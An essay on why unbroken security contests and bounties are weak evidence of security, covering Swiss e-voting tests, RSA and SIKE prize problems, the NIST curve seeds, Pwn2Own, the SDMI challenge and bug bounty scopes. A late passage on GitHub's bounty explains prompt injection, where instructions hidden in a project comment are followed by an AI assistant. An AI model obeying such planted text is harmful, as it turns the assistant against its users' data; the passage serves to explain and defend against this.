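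### The July 2026 test

The sixth public test ran from 6 to 24 July 2026. Swiss Post's spokesman Dauner reported in *Hacker test passed* (2026) that the digital ballot box had withstood the attacks. Participants submitted 85 reports, of which Swiss Post confirmed six: one of high severity, one medium and four low. The high-severity flaw could have affected the voting server's availability but not the security of votes already cast. Swiss Post paid out about 38,000 francs. In 2025 it had confirmed one finding, which was irrelevant to security, and paid 500 francs (Netzwoche, *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post*, 2026).

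"Passed" here means that nobody found a flaw that Swiss Post rated as critical. This is a reasonable summary, but it is a weaker claim than saying that nobody found a serious flaw. Availability also looks less secure than the headline suggests, since the most serious flaw concerned availability and the standing bounty excludes denial-of-service attacks.

Swiss Post measured participation by internet address, and counted 5,479 addresses from 107 countries, up from 2,600 addresses the year before. One tester can use many addresses, several colleagues can share one, and a visitor who opens the page and leaves adds one to the total. Registering in 2019 took more commitment than visiting a page, yet only one in 40 of those who registered filed a report. The address count therefore gives almost no idea of how much skilled work went into the attack.

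A more informative change, according to Dauner, was that 20 selected testers could examine the system in greater detail. Swiss IT Magazine's *Post startet neue Runde für Intrusion Tests am E-Voting-System* reports that Swiss Post relaxed some of the security measures in the test environment for this group. Attackers who start past the outer defences can test the inner ones. Swiss Post hasn't said how many of the six findings came from these 20 people, so the rise from one finding to six could be due to their access, the larger crowd or chance.

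### The failure in Basel

Four months before that test, in the national vote of 8 March 2026, officials in the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt their electronic ballot box, which held 2,048 votes, nearly all from citizens living abroad. A government spokesman says in Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) that they tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none worked. The Chancellery traced the problem to one of the canton's portable storage devices, which held a key needed for decryption. It said that Swiss Post's system and the encrypted votes were unaffected.

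On this account, the failure was operational and involved no intruder, but the account may not be final. Basel's public prosecutor later reported signs that raised "an initial suspicion of electoral fraud", according to Swissinfo, and the canton ordered an external investigation and suspended its online voting trial until the end of 2026. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) also raised the possibility of sabotage. In April, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Media releases* called a repeat very unlikely and announced that three other cantons, which had reviewed their procedures, could vote online in June.

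Whatever the cause, the equipment that failed was in a canton, and cantonal equipment was off limits to the 2019 testers. The current bounty offers €30,000 to €40,000 to anyone who gets a vote into the ballot box that officials can't decrypt. Much the same thing happened to 2,048 votes in Basel. Yet someone who showed that the canton's USB sticks could fail or be tampered with would probably earn nothing, because the bounty excludes physical attacks and anything outside its listed targets. The Chancellery may still be right that other means can control such risks better, but those means did not work in Basel, and a clean intrusion test could not have given any warning.

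### The 2010 trial in Washington, D.C.

An intrusion test can also show quickly that a system is insecure. In autumn 2010, Washington, D.C. planned to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website. The city published the source code, held a mock election and invited anyone to attack the system. Within 48 hours, a team from the University of Michigan had almost complete control of the election server, as Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues (2012) report in *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System*.

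The team found the vulnerability after a few hours of reading the code. Voters uploaded their ballots as files, and the server put part of each file's name into a command that it ran to encrypt the ballot. The server did not stop special characters in the name from acting as instructions, so the team could make it run a command by uploading a ballot with that command in its file name.

The attackers replaced every vote already cast, set the server to replace later ones, and worked out how nearly all the voters had voted. They also found a 937-page file with the login details of real voters, which would have let them vote in the real election. They made the "Thank You" page play the University of Michigan fight song. Officials took nearly two business days to notice the attack. The city dropped its plan to accept ballots online in that election.

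The rules of the four-day D.C. trial allowed a realistic attack on the whole web application, and the team could use the source code to plan it. Swiss Post's testers also had the source code, and they had several weeks. Nobody has taken over Swiss Post's servers in six tests, which is therefore some evidence that they have no vulnerability as easy to find as the one in D.C.

The D.C. trial also came close to finding nothing. The city announced it only three days before it was due to start. *J. Alex Halderman Testimony to D.C. City Council on Internet Voting Hack* (Halderman, 2010) states that, as far as the team's leader, Halderman, knew, no other team had been seriously engaged in the security testing throughout. If his team had been busy that week, the city might have reported that its system had withstood a public attack, and then used it to collect real votes. That October, Schneier repeated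 his old warning against taking survival as a sign of security.

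## Cryptographic prize problems and the breaking of SIKE

Swiss Post gives its testers a few weeks, while some cryptographic prize problems, such as the RSA challenges that Schneier thought fair, have stayed open for decades. Their algorithms are fully public, and experts wanted to study them even without a prize. An unclaimed prize of this kind is about as strong as a null result can be, but it mainly measures what known methods can do. In 2022, two researchers used a new method to break an encryption scheme called SIKE, exploiting a weakness that its unclaimed prize had not revealed.

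### RSA-129

RSA is a public-key encryption system named after its inventors, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. Each user publishes a large number, the modulus, which is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the modulus into these primes can read the user's messages. In August 1977, the inventors presented a 129-digit modulus and an encrypted message in Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*, and offered $100 to the first person to decode it. Rivest estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years.

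*The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, describes how they factored RSA-129 on 2 April 1994, 17 years after the challenge was published. The paper's title is the decoded message. About 600 volunteers lent them more than 1,600 machines for just under 220 days. The prize had officially expired in 1982, but nobody involved remembered that until the message was revealed.

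Rivest's estimate assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and reduce the result by the modulus a billion times a second, a speed that still seemed fanciful in 1994. But it was based on the best factoring algorithm known when he made it, with no allowance for better ones. Rivest could not recall how he had worked it out, so Atkins and colleagues tried to reconstruct it. Pollard's rho method finds a prime factor p in about 2√p steps of two multiplications each, so a 63-digit factor needs up to 1.3 × 10^32 multiplications, which would take the assumed machine 4 quadrillion years. This is a tenth of Rivest's figure, and they suspect that he miscounted the zeros.

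The extra zero hardly matters. By 1994 the same imaginary machine, running the newer elliptic curve method, would have had a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than Rivest's estimate. Rivest had estimated the running time of one method, and the inventors concluded from that estimate that the message "will never be recovered".

### Extrapolating from smaller numbers

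In 1991, RSA Laboratories turned the single puzzle into a graded series, with challenge numbers from 100 to 617 digits long. A graded series gives more information than one hard problem because observers can see how much work each size takes and extrapolate to the sizes people use. Anyone can check a claimed solution by multiplying the two factors, which avoids disputes about judging.

The projection needs a formula for how the work grows. For the quadratic sieve, the method that broke RSA-129, the work to factor a number n grows roughly as

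L(n) = exp(√(ln n × ln ln n)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If factoring n₁ took time t, then factoring n₂ with the same program should take about t × L(n₂)/L(n₁). The exact formula has a correction in the exponent that fades as n grows. Nobody knows its size for numbers of practical length, so people usually leave it out.

Atkins and colleagues compared two such projections with the work actually done, measured in mips years. A mips year is the work a computer does in one year at a million instructions a second.

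| Projection | Predicted mips years | Actual mips years |
|---|---|---|
| From 116 to 120 digits | 950 | 825 |
| From 120 to 129 digits | 4,200 | 4,000 to 6,000 |

Both projections were good. The team then considered 512-bit numbers, which have 155 digits and were a common size for RSA keys. The formula implied that factoring one would be about 92 times as hard as factoring RSA-129 and would take at least 500,000 mips years. But the team warned that this estimate was for an old algorithm, and that a newer one, the number field sieve, already looked better. Because the 1977 estimate had turned out so badly, the team chose not to make a firm prediction. Five years later, another team factored a 155-digit challenge number with the number field sieve.

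### The RSA numbers in 2026

RSA Laboratories ended the challenge in 2007, but people kept working on the numbers without the prizes. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced that he had factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, with the help of graphics processors and AI agents, according to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo). Sixteen days after that record, Steve Weis of Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to factor the 896-bit RSA-896. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two prime factors, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis ran the job on idle graphics processors.

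The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* attributes the year's factoring records to engineering that made the number field sieve faster, not to new mathematics. RSA-2048, whose size is standard for keys today, was still unbroken on 1 December 2026. The site extrapolates that it is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896.

That figure depends on a much longer extrapolation than the ones in the table. Atkins and colleagues blamed the neglected correction for part of their error in extrapolating over nine digits, and the gap from RSA-896 to RSA-2048 is 347 digits. Their formula understated the work, which is the safer error for people who rely on RSA. A better algorithm would reduce the work, and the factoring records can't be used to predict when one might be found. A large quantum computer could also factor quickly with Shor's algorithm, although the largest number the site lists for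 that method is 21.

The records also don't cover attacks that depend on how people use RSA. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an attack on "textbook" RSA, which lacks the padding that normal use adds. The attack isn't very practical yet, but it might affect privacy services run by Apple and Cloudflare.

### SIKE and its prize

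SIKE was an entry in NIST's competition for quantum-resistant encryption. As in the AES competition, designers published their designs in full, and any weakness counted, however impractical. SIKE built on SIDH, a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011, so experts had more than a decade to study the underlying idea.

Microsoft added a graded challenge with two reduced versions, $IKEp182 and $IKEp217. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives the prize for the larger one as $50,000. The number in each name is the bit length of the prime p, which sets the size of the problem. The versions meant for real use had primes of 434 to 751 bits.

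On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the competition's fourth round. On 30 July, a user called Doge Protocol told NIST's public forum about a new paper by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven. According to the results quoted in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), Castryck and Decru's program ran on a single processor core and solved $IKEp182 in about 4 minutes and $IKEp217 in about 6. It broke the smallest real version of SIKE in about 62 minutes.

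### Why the published points mattered

An elliptic curve is the set of points that satisfy a certain kind of equation, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. An isogeny is a map from one curve to another that respects this addition. In SIDH, Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Each chooses a secret isogeny and publishes the curve it leads to. An eavesdropper who sees only the starting and ending curves has to find the isogeny between them, and nobody knows a fast way to do this.

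Alice and Bob need more than that to agree on a key, because each has to apply their own secret map starting from the other's curve. So Bob also publishes where his map φ sends two agreed points, P and Q, and Alice does the same with hers. These published points are the auxiliary information. Because an isogeny respects addition, anyone who knows φ(P) and φ(Q) can compute φ(aP + bQ) = aφ(P) + bφ(Q) for any whole numbers a and b, so an eavesdropper knows what the secret map does to an enormous number of points.

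In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru (2023) turned this into a way to find the map. The secret is a long chain of small steps, each with about three options. The attacker guesses one step and uses the published points to join two elliptic curves into a two-dimensional object. The attacker then tests the guess with Kani's reducibility criterion, a theorem of pure mathematics. A certain map takes the object to another one, which splits into two curves again if the guess is right and almost certainly doesn't if it is wrong.

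The attacker can therefore confirm each step before moving to the next. A chain of 100 steps with three options each has 3^100 possible forms, or about 5 × 10^47. Testing one step at a time takes at most 300 tests.

The problem without the auxiliary points remains unbroken. Onuki (2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, presents both versions and marks only the one with the points as attacked. SIKE's security had always depended on the version with the points, which is easier.

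### What the unclaimed $50,000 measured

Before the attack, the best general method on an ordinary computer took a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of p, so every four extra bits in p doubled the work. By that rule, the smallest real version was 2^54 (about 20 million billion) times as hard to break as $IKEp217. The new attack took only ten times as long on the smallest real version as on $IKEp217. The table compares the old rule with the running times of the original program and of a faster one in NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*.

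| Version | Work relative to $IKEp217 under the old rule | Original program | NCC Group's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| $IKEp217 | 1 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| SIKEp434 | 2^54 | 62 minutes | 10 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2^72 | 2 h 19 min | 15 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 2^98 | 8 h 15 min | 25 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 2^134 | 20 h 37 min | 1 to 2 hours |

The unclaimed prize was good evidence that the old search was impractical at 217 bits, and the rule correctly implied that the same search was hopeless at 434. None of this was evidence about a method that used the published points. A larger prize or a third reduced version would have had the same limitation, unless it had attracted someone who knew the right mathematics.

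Expert analysis had already pointed towards the weakness. Castryck and Decru list two earlier attacks that exploited the exchanged points, one on versions of SIDH with unbalanced parameters and one on users who keep the same key for many exchanges. Neither attack solved Microsoft's instances, so neither qualified for the prize.

Researchers made unexpected advances against RSA too, but it remained usable because factoring still gets much harder as the numbers grow, so users could switch to longer keys. The running time of the main attack on SIKE grows so slowly with key length that longer keys don't help. Changing the public starting curve would not have fully repaired SIKE either. The main attack relies on knowing that curve's internal structure, but *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, a follow-up, proves that an attack much faster than exhaustive search exists even when the structure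 is unknown.

### A bounty that everyone searched in the wrong place

A more recent prize had almost no restrictions and still went unclaimed for three years. It concerned the elliptic curves that NIST standardised in 2000, which now secure much of the web. Each has an equation of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied a number called a seed for each curve, and hashing the seed produces b. The hash stops a designer from choosing b directly, but the NSA could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only the agency knew about. The NSA never explained where the seeds came from.

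The best clue came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who generated the seeds. He recalled hashing a joke like "Jerry deserves a raise", but had forgotten the exact words, and he died in early 2023. That October, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered $12,288 for the inputs behind the five seeds, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. The rules allowed any method, including tracking down NSA employees.

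Valsorda addressed the offer to people who crack passwords, and advised them on the punctuation and counters to try with each phrase. He warned that human memory is "notoriously fallible", but searchers still relied on the story, including a group from the Ethereum cryptocurrency community that announced its effort in *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty*. Owen (2026) reports in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that some Anthropic employees also tried joke phrases and found nothing.

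In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the phrase theory. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock, not from a phrase.

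Generators of this type multiply their current state by a constant, add a second constant and keep the remainder after dividing by a third. With constants 5, 3 and 16, a state of 7 becomes 6, because 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 16. The step can be reversed by subtracting 3, multiplying by 13 and again keeping the remainder, because multiplying by 13 undoes multiplication by 5 modulo 16. Starting from 6, this gives 39, which leaves a remainder of 7.

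According to Owen, Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used a generator from a 1990s software library, and wrote a scanner to look for traces of it. In some seeds, every 32-bit block began with a zero bit, which had a 1 in 5,810 probability of happening by chance. This pattern fitted a generator that outputs 31 bits at a time. Claude then reconstructed the generator's states and ran them backwards. The five seeds in the bounty, and five more from a related standard, all traced back to clock times between May 1997 and April 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result with his own program.

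With the right hypothesis, the search was small enough for one desktop computer to finish in hours. The years 1997 and 1998 contain 63 million seconds. The seed for P-256, the most used of the curves, was the 1,842nd candidate after its starting time, and each candidate took 20 steps of the generator. Trying every second of both years as a starting time, to that depth, takes about 2.3 trillion steps. Password crackers could have found the seed in 2023, but they were testing jokes instead of starting times.

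The three-year null result was therefore evidence only against the phrases people had tried. The rules permitted every approach, but the hint narrowed the search as much as a scope exclusion would have. It is harder to say how much of the success came from Claude's ability and how much from the absence of the hint. A fair comparison would need human experts who had never heard the story. Cook (2026) also cautions in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that finding the seeds took a lot of brute force, which is different from finding a weakness in encryption.

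The answer was reassuring about the curves themselves. In 2017, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how someone with 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed could have produced a curve from a hypothetical weak class. Valsorda calculates that choosing among clock times in those two years, with some leeway over which candidate to accept, gives barely 30 bits. He still can't explain why the NSA's program skipped about half of the seeds that would have worked.

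### The case for long public analysis

AI models have also found mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic schemes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme in the third round of another NIST competition. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, Claude Mythos Preview halved HAWK's effective key strength in 60 hours for about $100,000. Key strength is measured in bits, so halving it reduces an attacker's work to roughly the square root of what it was. Surviving two years of human review is clearly weaker evidence of security now that attackers can use such models.

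Public analysis is still valuable. Researchers found the attacks on SIKE and HAWK because the designers had published everything. NIST had standardised neither scheme, and the competitions are meant to remove weak designs. SIKE's place in the fourth round meant that it was worth more study, which it needed. A private review would probably have involved fewer people, and might well have missed the same flaw without anyone outside finding out.

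Long analysis, unlike any single contest, can also support a conclusion about whether someone secretly knows of a weakness. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have exploited a weakness in the NIST curves that 15 years of outside research had missed. Valsorda, who now puts that research at 25 years, says practitioners had no serious concerns even before the seeds were explained. The argument is stronger for these curves than it was for SIDH, which had been studied for 11 years and was used far less, so fewer people had reason to look for weaknesses.

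How long a scheme has gone unbroken is only a rough guide to the amount and variety of work done to break it, as SIDH's 11 years show. But evidence still builds up over time, and new schemes start without it. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over their main rival, just as quantum-resistant signatures, which have been under attack for much less time, are about to replace them.

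## Time-limited contests at Pwn2Own and in the SDMI music challenge

Many hacking contests last only a few days or weeks, whereas cryptographers can study a cipher for decades. When nobody wins such a contest, that shows only that nobody brought a working attack by the deadline. For example, Google's Chrome browser went unbroken for three years at the Pwn2Own contest, and then three attacks broke it in one week.

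### How Pwn2Own works

At Pwn2Own, researchers demonstrate live attacks on software and devices chosen by the organiser, the Zero Day Initiative. This programme of the security company Trend Micro also buys reports of software flaws throughout the year. Contestants bring an exploit, a program that uses one or more flaws to take control of the target. The flaws should be zero-days, meaning the vendor does not yet know about them.

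The Zero Day Initiative's rules for its Berlin contest of 14 to 16 May 2026 required contestants to register for specific targets by 7 May. If several people chose the same target, a random draw decided their order. Each contestant had half an hour, excluding setup time, for three attempts of ten minutes each. The targets ran the latest, fully patched software, normally in its default configuration. The first person to run their own code on a target won the full prize, but only if they immediately handed over the exploit and a paper explaining every flaw it used. The organiser passes these details to the vendor.

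The half hour on stage is short because contestants develop their attacks beforehand. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) invited entries on 12 March, two months before the contest. In 2012, the French company VUPEN spent six weeks planning its attack on Chrome (The Verge, *Google Chrome the first browser hacked at Pwn2Own 2012*), which took less than five minutes on stage (Linux Today, *Chrome Hacked at Pwn2Own and Pwnium Contests*).

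The time slot mainly tests whether an exploit is reliable. One that works one time in five will fail three independent attempts about half the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51. A criminal who tried it once on each of thousands of computers would break into about a fifth of them, so an exploit can fail at Pwn2Own and still be dangerous.

### Chrome's record from 2009 to 2012

Chrome survived Pwn2Own in 2009 and 2010, and by the March 2011 contest, news reports were suggesting that it might do so for a third year in a row. A forum user objected in the thread *Pwn2Own 2011* that nobody had attacked Chrome in 2010. Prince (2011), in *Google Offers $20K Prize for Chrome Exploit in Pwn2Own Contest*, also wrote that Chrome had come through that year "untargeted and unscathed".

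The 2011 Pwn2Own contest was not going to include Chrome until Google volunteered to sponsor its participation, according to Chromium Blog's *Chromium to Feature in Pwn2Own Contest!* (2011). On the first day, Google would pay $20,000 for an attack that used only flaws in Chrome and escaped its sandbox, which keeps malicious web pages away from the rest of the computer. On the next two days, contestants could also use flaws in the operating system, and Google would pay half of the $20,000 prize. Google said it was not betting that Chrome couldn't be hacked.

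Two entrants registered for Chrome, according to IT World Canada's *Google’s Chrome untouched at Pwn2Own hack match*. Moatz Khader did not turn up, and Team Anon decided to work on its attack on a BlackBerry phone instead. Nobody tried to break Chrome, but BetaNews' *Google pwns* (2011) suggested that the task "might have proved too difficult".

In 2012, Pwn2Own began ranking teams by points and offered the winner $60,000, as *French team brings down IE9 at Pwn2Own* (2012) reports. Google had promised to add $20,000 for Chrome flaws, according to Internet News' *Did Google Pwn Pwn2Own?*, but it withdrew and ran its own contest, Pwnium, at the same conference. Pwnium had a $1 million fund and paid $60,000, $40,000 or $20,000 for an exploit, depending on the severity and kind of flaws, according to a report on Vulners.

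Contestants broke Chrome in both contests. At Pwn2Own, VUPEN used two flaws, one of them to escape the sandbox. The company sold exploits to government customers. *Pwn2Own 2012* (l33tdawg, 2012) reports that it chose Chrome deliberately. Datamation's *Google Chrome the first browser hacked at Pwn2Own 2012* quotes VUPEN's co-founder, Chaouki Bekrar, who had seen headlines the year before that no one could hack Chrome and wanted to prove them wrong.

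The researcher Sergey Glazunov succeeded at Pwnium before the conference's first session began. Chrome Blog's *Pwnium* (2012) reports that Google paid $120,000 for two submissions that week and protected users within 24 hours of each report. A second Pwnium followed in October, and Chromium Blog's *Pwnium 2* (2012) announced another $60,000 for a full exploit by Pinkie Pie, a returning winner.

### Why nobody had broken Chrome before

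Chrome seems to have been harder to attack than its rivals. In 2011, VUPEN broke Apple's Safari for a $15,000 prize and left Google's $20,000 prize for Chrome unclaimed. Even after beating Chrome's sandbox, Bekrar called it "the most secure sandbox out there". A skilled team's decision to attack something else is therefore some evidence about the relative difficulty of an attack, but it doesn't show that an attack was impossible.

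The $20,000 prize was too small for the work. At Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, it would pay one person for four weeks. VUPEN's team prepared for six weeks, which at that rate costs $30,000 per person. When the top prize rose to $60,000, three exploits appeared within days. The money may not have been the only cause, because headlines had also made Chrome a prestigious target and a year of updates had changed its code.

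The scope had also changed. In 2012 Pwn2Own allowed flaws in Flash, a plug-in that came with Chrome, according to Softpedia's *Google put out patches for the exploits it was informed about*. This may have helped VUPEN, but it can't explain Glazunov's success. TechCentral.ie's *Chrome succumbs to Pwn2Own contest hack* reports that his exploit appeared to qualify for Pwnium's top award, which was for attacks that relied only on flaws in Chrome itself.

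Disclosure terms affected who took part in which contest. According to Softpedia, VUPEN refused to reveal its exploit and said it would sell the details to the highest bidder, and such secrecy was one of Google's main reasons for leaving Pwn2Own. Glazunov was willing to tell Google everything for $60,000. For a company like VUPEN, the value of an exploit depends on the vendor not knowing about it. A contest that requires disclosure can therefore miss existing attacks whose owners can sell them for more elsewhere.

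The results from 2010 and 2011 are thus very weak evidence of Chrome's security. Datamation, repeating a ZDNet report, states that no teams had found vulnerabilities in Chrome in the previous two years. But people were reporting Chrome flaws outside the contest, where Google had offered bounties of up to $3,133.70 per flaw since about the start of 2010.

### Failed, withdrawn and missing entries in 2026

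The Berlin contest of May 2026 had 31 targets. The schedule in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists no entries for 13 of them. Over three days, contestants broke 15 of the remaining 18, counting attacks that used already known flaws. The daily results from Childs show that the other three survived.

| Target | Scheduled entries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 3 | Two withdrawals, one attempt ran out of time |
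| Safari | 2 | One withdrawal, one attempt ran out of time |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | 1 | Attempt ran out of time |
| Chrome and 12 others | 0 | No attempt |

Chrome again had no challenger, although the prize for escaping its sandbox had risen to $175,000. Orange Tsai of the DEVCORE team won $175,000 for chaining four flaws to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser, which, like Chrome, is built on Chromium. Those flaws may have been specific to Edge, so the result doesn't show that Chrome was vulnerable, but it is a reason not to conclude much from the lack of entries against Chrome.

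Firefox probably survived because the contest had too few places. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reports that close to 100 entries arrived in the 72 hours before registration closed. Childs, the Zero Day Initiative's head of threat awareness, attributed the rush to researchers who used AI tools to find flaws and write their registration documents. For the first time in the contest's 19 years, the organiser turned away people with working exploits.

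One of them, ggwhyp, had a complete attack on Firefox and reported it to the browser's maker, Mozilla, instead. Mozilla fixed the flaws the week of the contest, and Childs confirmed that the fix ruined other contestants' Firefox entries. Several people could apparently have broken Firefox a few days earlier. The patched version was safer than the previous one, but its survival doesn't show how hard it is to find another flaw.

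A single failed attempt is weak evidence too. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* lists eight failures, each against a different target. Other contestants broke five of those targets during the same three days. Childs reported that Stephen Fewer of Rapid7 ran out of time against Microsoft SharePoint on Friday, and that a contestant called splitline broke it with two flaws on Saturday. Without splitline's entry, SharePoint would have finished the contest unbroken.

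The organiser changed the entry rules for its next contest, in Ireland in October. Childs (2026) announced in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* a limit of 80 entries and a requirement that contestants have earned at least $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative, with up to ten places for newcomers. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) lists more than 60 entries, and Gibson (2026) reports in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* that contestants revealed 98 zero-days. Berlin had produced 47. The new rules evidently did not leave the contest short of skilled contestants, but they could still exclude someone whose first good exploit would have broken a surviving target.

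A large prize doesn't guarantee an attempt either. At the 2025 contest in Ireland, a researcher was due to demonstrate an exploit for the messaging app WhatsApp, for a prize of $1 million, but withdrew at the last minute. Childs later wrote that the contest had come close to featuring a working exploit. SecurityWeek's *Pwn2Own WhatsApp Hacker Says Exploit Privately Disclosed to Meta* reports doubts about whether the exploit was technically viable, and the withdrawal left the audience unable to judge.

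The 2025 contest also invited attacks on phones through their USB ports, but nobody entered that category, so the contest provided no evidence that the ports were secure. A year later, Kyeongmin Kim of KAIST Hacking Lab registered to attack Google's Pixel 10 through its USB port.

### Three weeks to break a secret system

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a consortium that wanted to prevent music piracy. In September 2000 it offered $10,000 and gave the public about three weeks to defeat six technologies. Four were watermarks, identifying signals hidden in the music, which contestants had to remove from sample songs.

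Craver, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Reading Between the Lines*, explain that SDMI gave contestants no documentation of how the technologies worked and no direct access to the software that inserted or detected the watermarks. Contestants could submit altered songs to an automated judge, which gave only limited feedback. Pwn2Own contestants can study their own copy of the target for months before their 30 minutes on stage. SDMI's contestants had to work out what they were attacking after the contest began, so their three-week limit allowed less work than Pwn2Own's 30-minute limit. At Schneier's rate, three weeks of full-time work would cost $15,000, which is more than the prize.

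This deadline had little to do with the threat that SDMI faced, because music pirates would have had years to study the watermark in any music on sale. Schneier (2001), in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, adds that a single skilled person could remove the watermark and post the music online, or write a tool that let everyone else do it. The record companies needed to know whether anyone would ever find an attack, but the challenge could only show which attacks were ready by early October 2000.

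Even so, researchers from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, including Edward Felten of Princeton, said they had broken four of the six technologies. SDMI said that only two had been broken. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because they had no way to run SDMI's watermark detectors, whereas anyone can check the factors of an RSA number. Schneier doubted that the dispute mattered much, and asked why anyone would trust the remaining technologies even if SDMI was right.

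To collect the prize, winners of the SDMI challenge had to keep their results confidential. Felten's group declined the money and its conditions, according to Slashdot. If the group had accepted, the public might have heard only SDMI's version. When a contest pays successful attackers to keep quiet, outsiders can learn very little from the absence of published breaks.

Reviewers accepted the group's paper for a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On 9 April, SDMI's lawyer Matthew Oppenheim warned the researchers in a letter quoted in Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*. He argued that publication would go beyond what the challenge's click-through agreement allowed and could expose them to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against circumventing copy protection.

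In a statement headed *Reading Between the Lines*, Felten (2001) told the workshop on 26 April that the group would not present its paper. By then the letter had leaked, and at least one website had posted the paper in full. Scott Craver presented the paper later that year at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington, D.C. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this a partial victory because he expected the organisations that had tried to suppress the paper to keep trying.

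## Bug bounties and their out-of-scope lists

Pwn2Own lasts three days, but a bug bounty usually stays open all year. Its null result is therefore usually a statistic such as "no critical reports this year" rather than a claim that nobody broke in. That statistic counts only the reports that the company accepted and rated as critical, and each company publishes a list of what it won't accept. In 2026, the chipmaker AMD's bounty programme rejected a serious flaw as out of scope, and AMD fixed it only after the finder wrote about it publicly.

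### The life of a report

The code-hosting site GitHub publishes unusually detailed bug bounty rules. Its scope page lists the web domains researchers may attack. Testing any other domain earns no reward and is not covered by GitHub's safe harbour, its promise to treat testing as authorised and not to take legal action against testers.

Researchers report flaws to GitHub through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes, and include written steps for reproducing the problem. An engineer then triages each report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, in scope and new. If several people report the same flaw, GitHub pays only the first.

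At least two GitHub engineers must agree on a flaw's severity and the payment for it. GitHub rates running one's own code on a production server as critical, for example, and reading issue titles in someone's private project as medium. A flaw that looks critical can get a lower rating if another defence limits the damage. Researchers may publish their findings, but GitHub asks them to wait until it has released a fix.

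### Three kinds of exclusion

GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* lists dozens of findings that earn nothing. Its introduction describes them all as features working as intended or low risks that GitHub accepts, but the list combines findings excluded for at least three different reasons.

| Reason | Examples from GitHub's list |
|---|---|
| Testing would do harm | Flooding the site with traffic |
| GitHub considers the finding unimportant | Discovering whether an email address has an account; using response times to discover whether a private project exists |
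| GitHub doesn't control the asset | Flaws in other people's software that GitHub uses; flaws in code that users host on the site |

GitHub bans traffic floods from its bug bounty because they would disrupt its users. It has plans for dealing with floods, but because of the ban, a lack of reports provides no evidence about whether those plans work.

When GitHub considers a finding unimportant, it often already knows that the attack works. For example, it says its architecture prevents it from systematically blocking timing attacks on private projects. Most users may not care, but someone who guesses the name of an unannounced product could confirm that a project for it exists.

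The third group leaves real routes open to attackers, who can exploit software no matter who owns it. GitHub sends reports about third-party software to the software's maintainers, but may make an exception if the flaw seriously affects GitHub's own systems or customers' data.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. An attacker hides instructions in text that an AI assistant will read, such as a comment on a project, and the assistant follows them. GitHub pays for reports of this only if the researcher demonstrates a concrete harm, such as exposing data from another project. In a 2026 post on its bounty, GitHub argues that users who feed untrusted content to an AI tool have chosen to trust that content. But people also ask AI tools to analyse unfamiliar code to help them decide whether to trust it.

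### Studies of bounty rules and rejected reports

Companies can make the same exclusion for different reasons. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, found that some companies exclude denial-of-service attacks because they already know they are vulnerable to them. The team collected the rules of 111 HackerOne programmes in January 2016 and sorted the statements into 12 categories. Companies also excluded websites run by suppliers, customers or business partners, and a few told researchers to attack a test copy instead of the live site.

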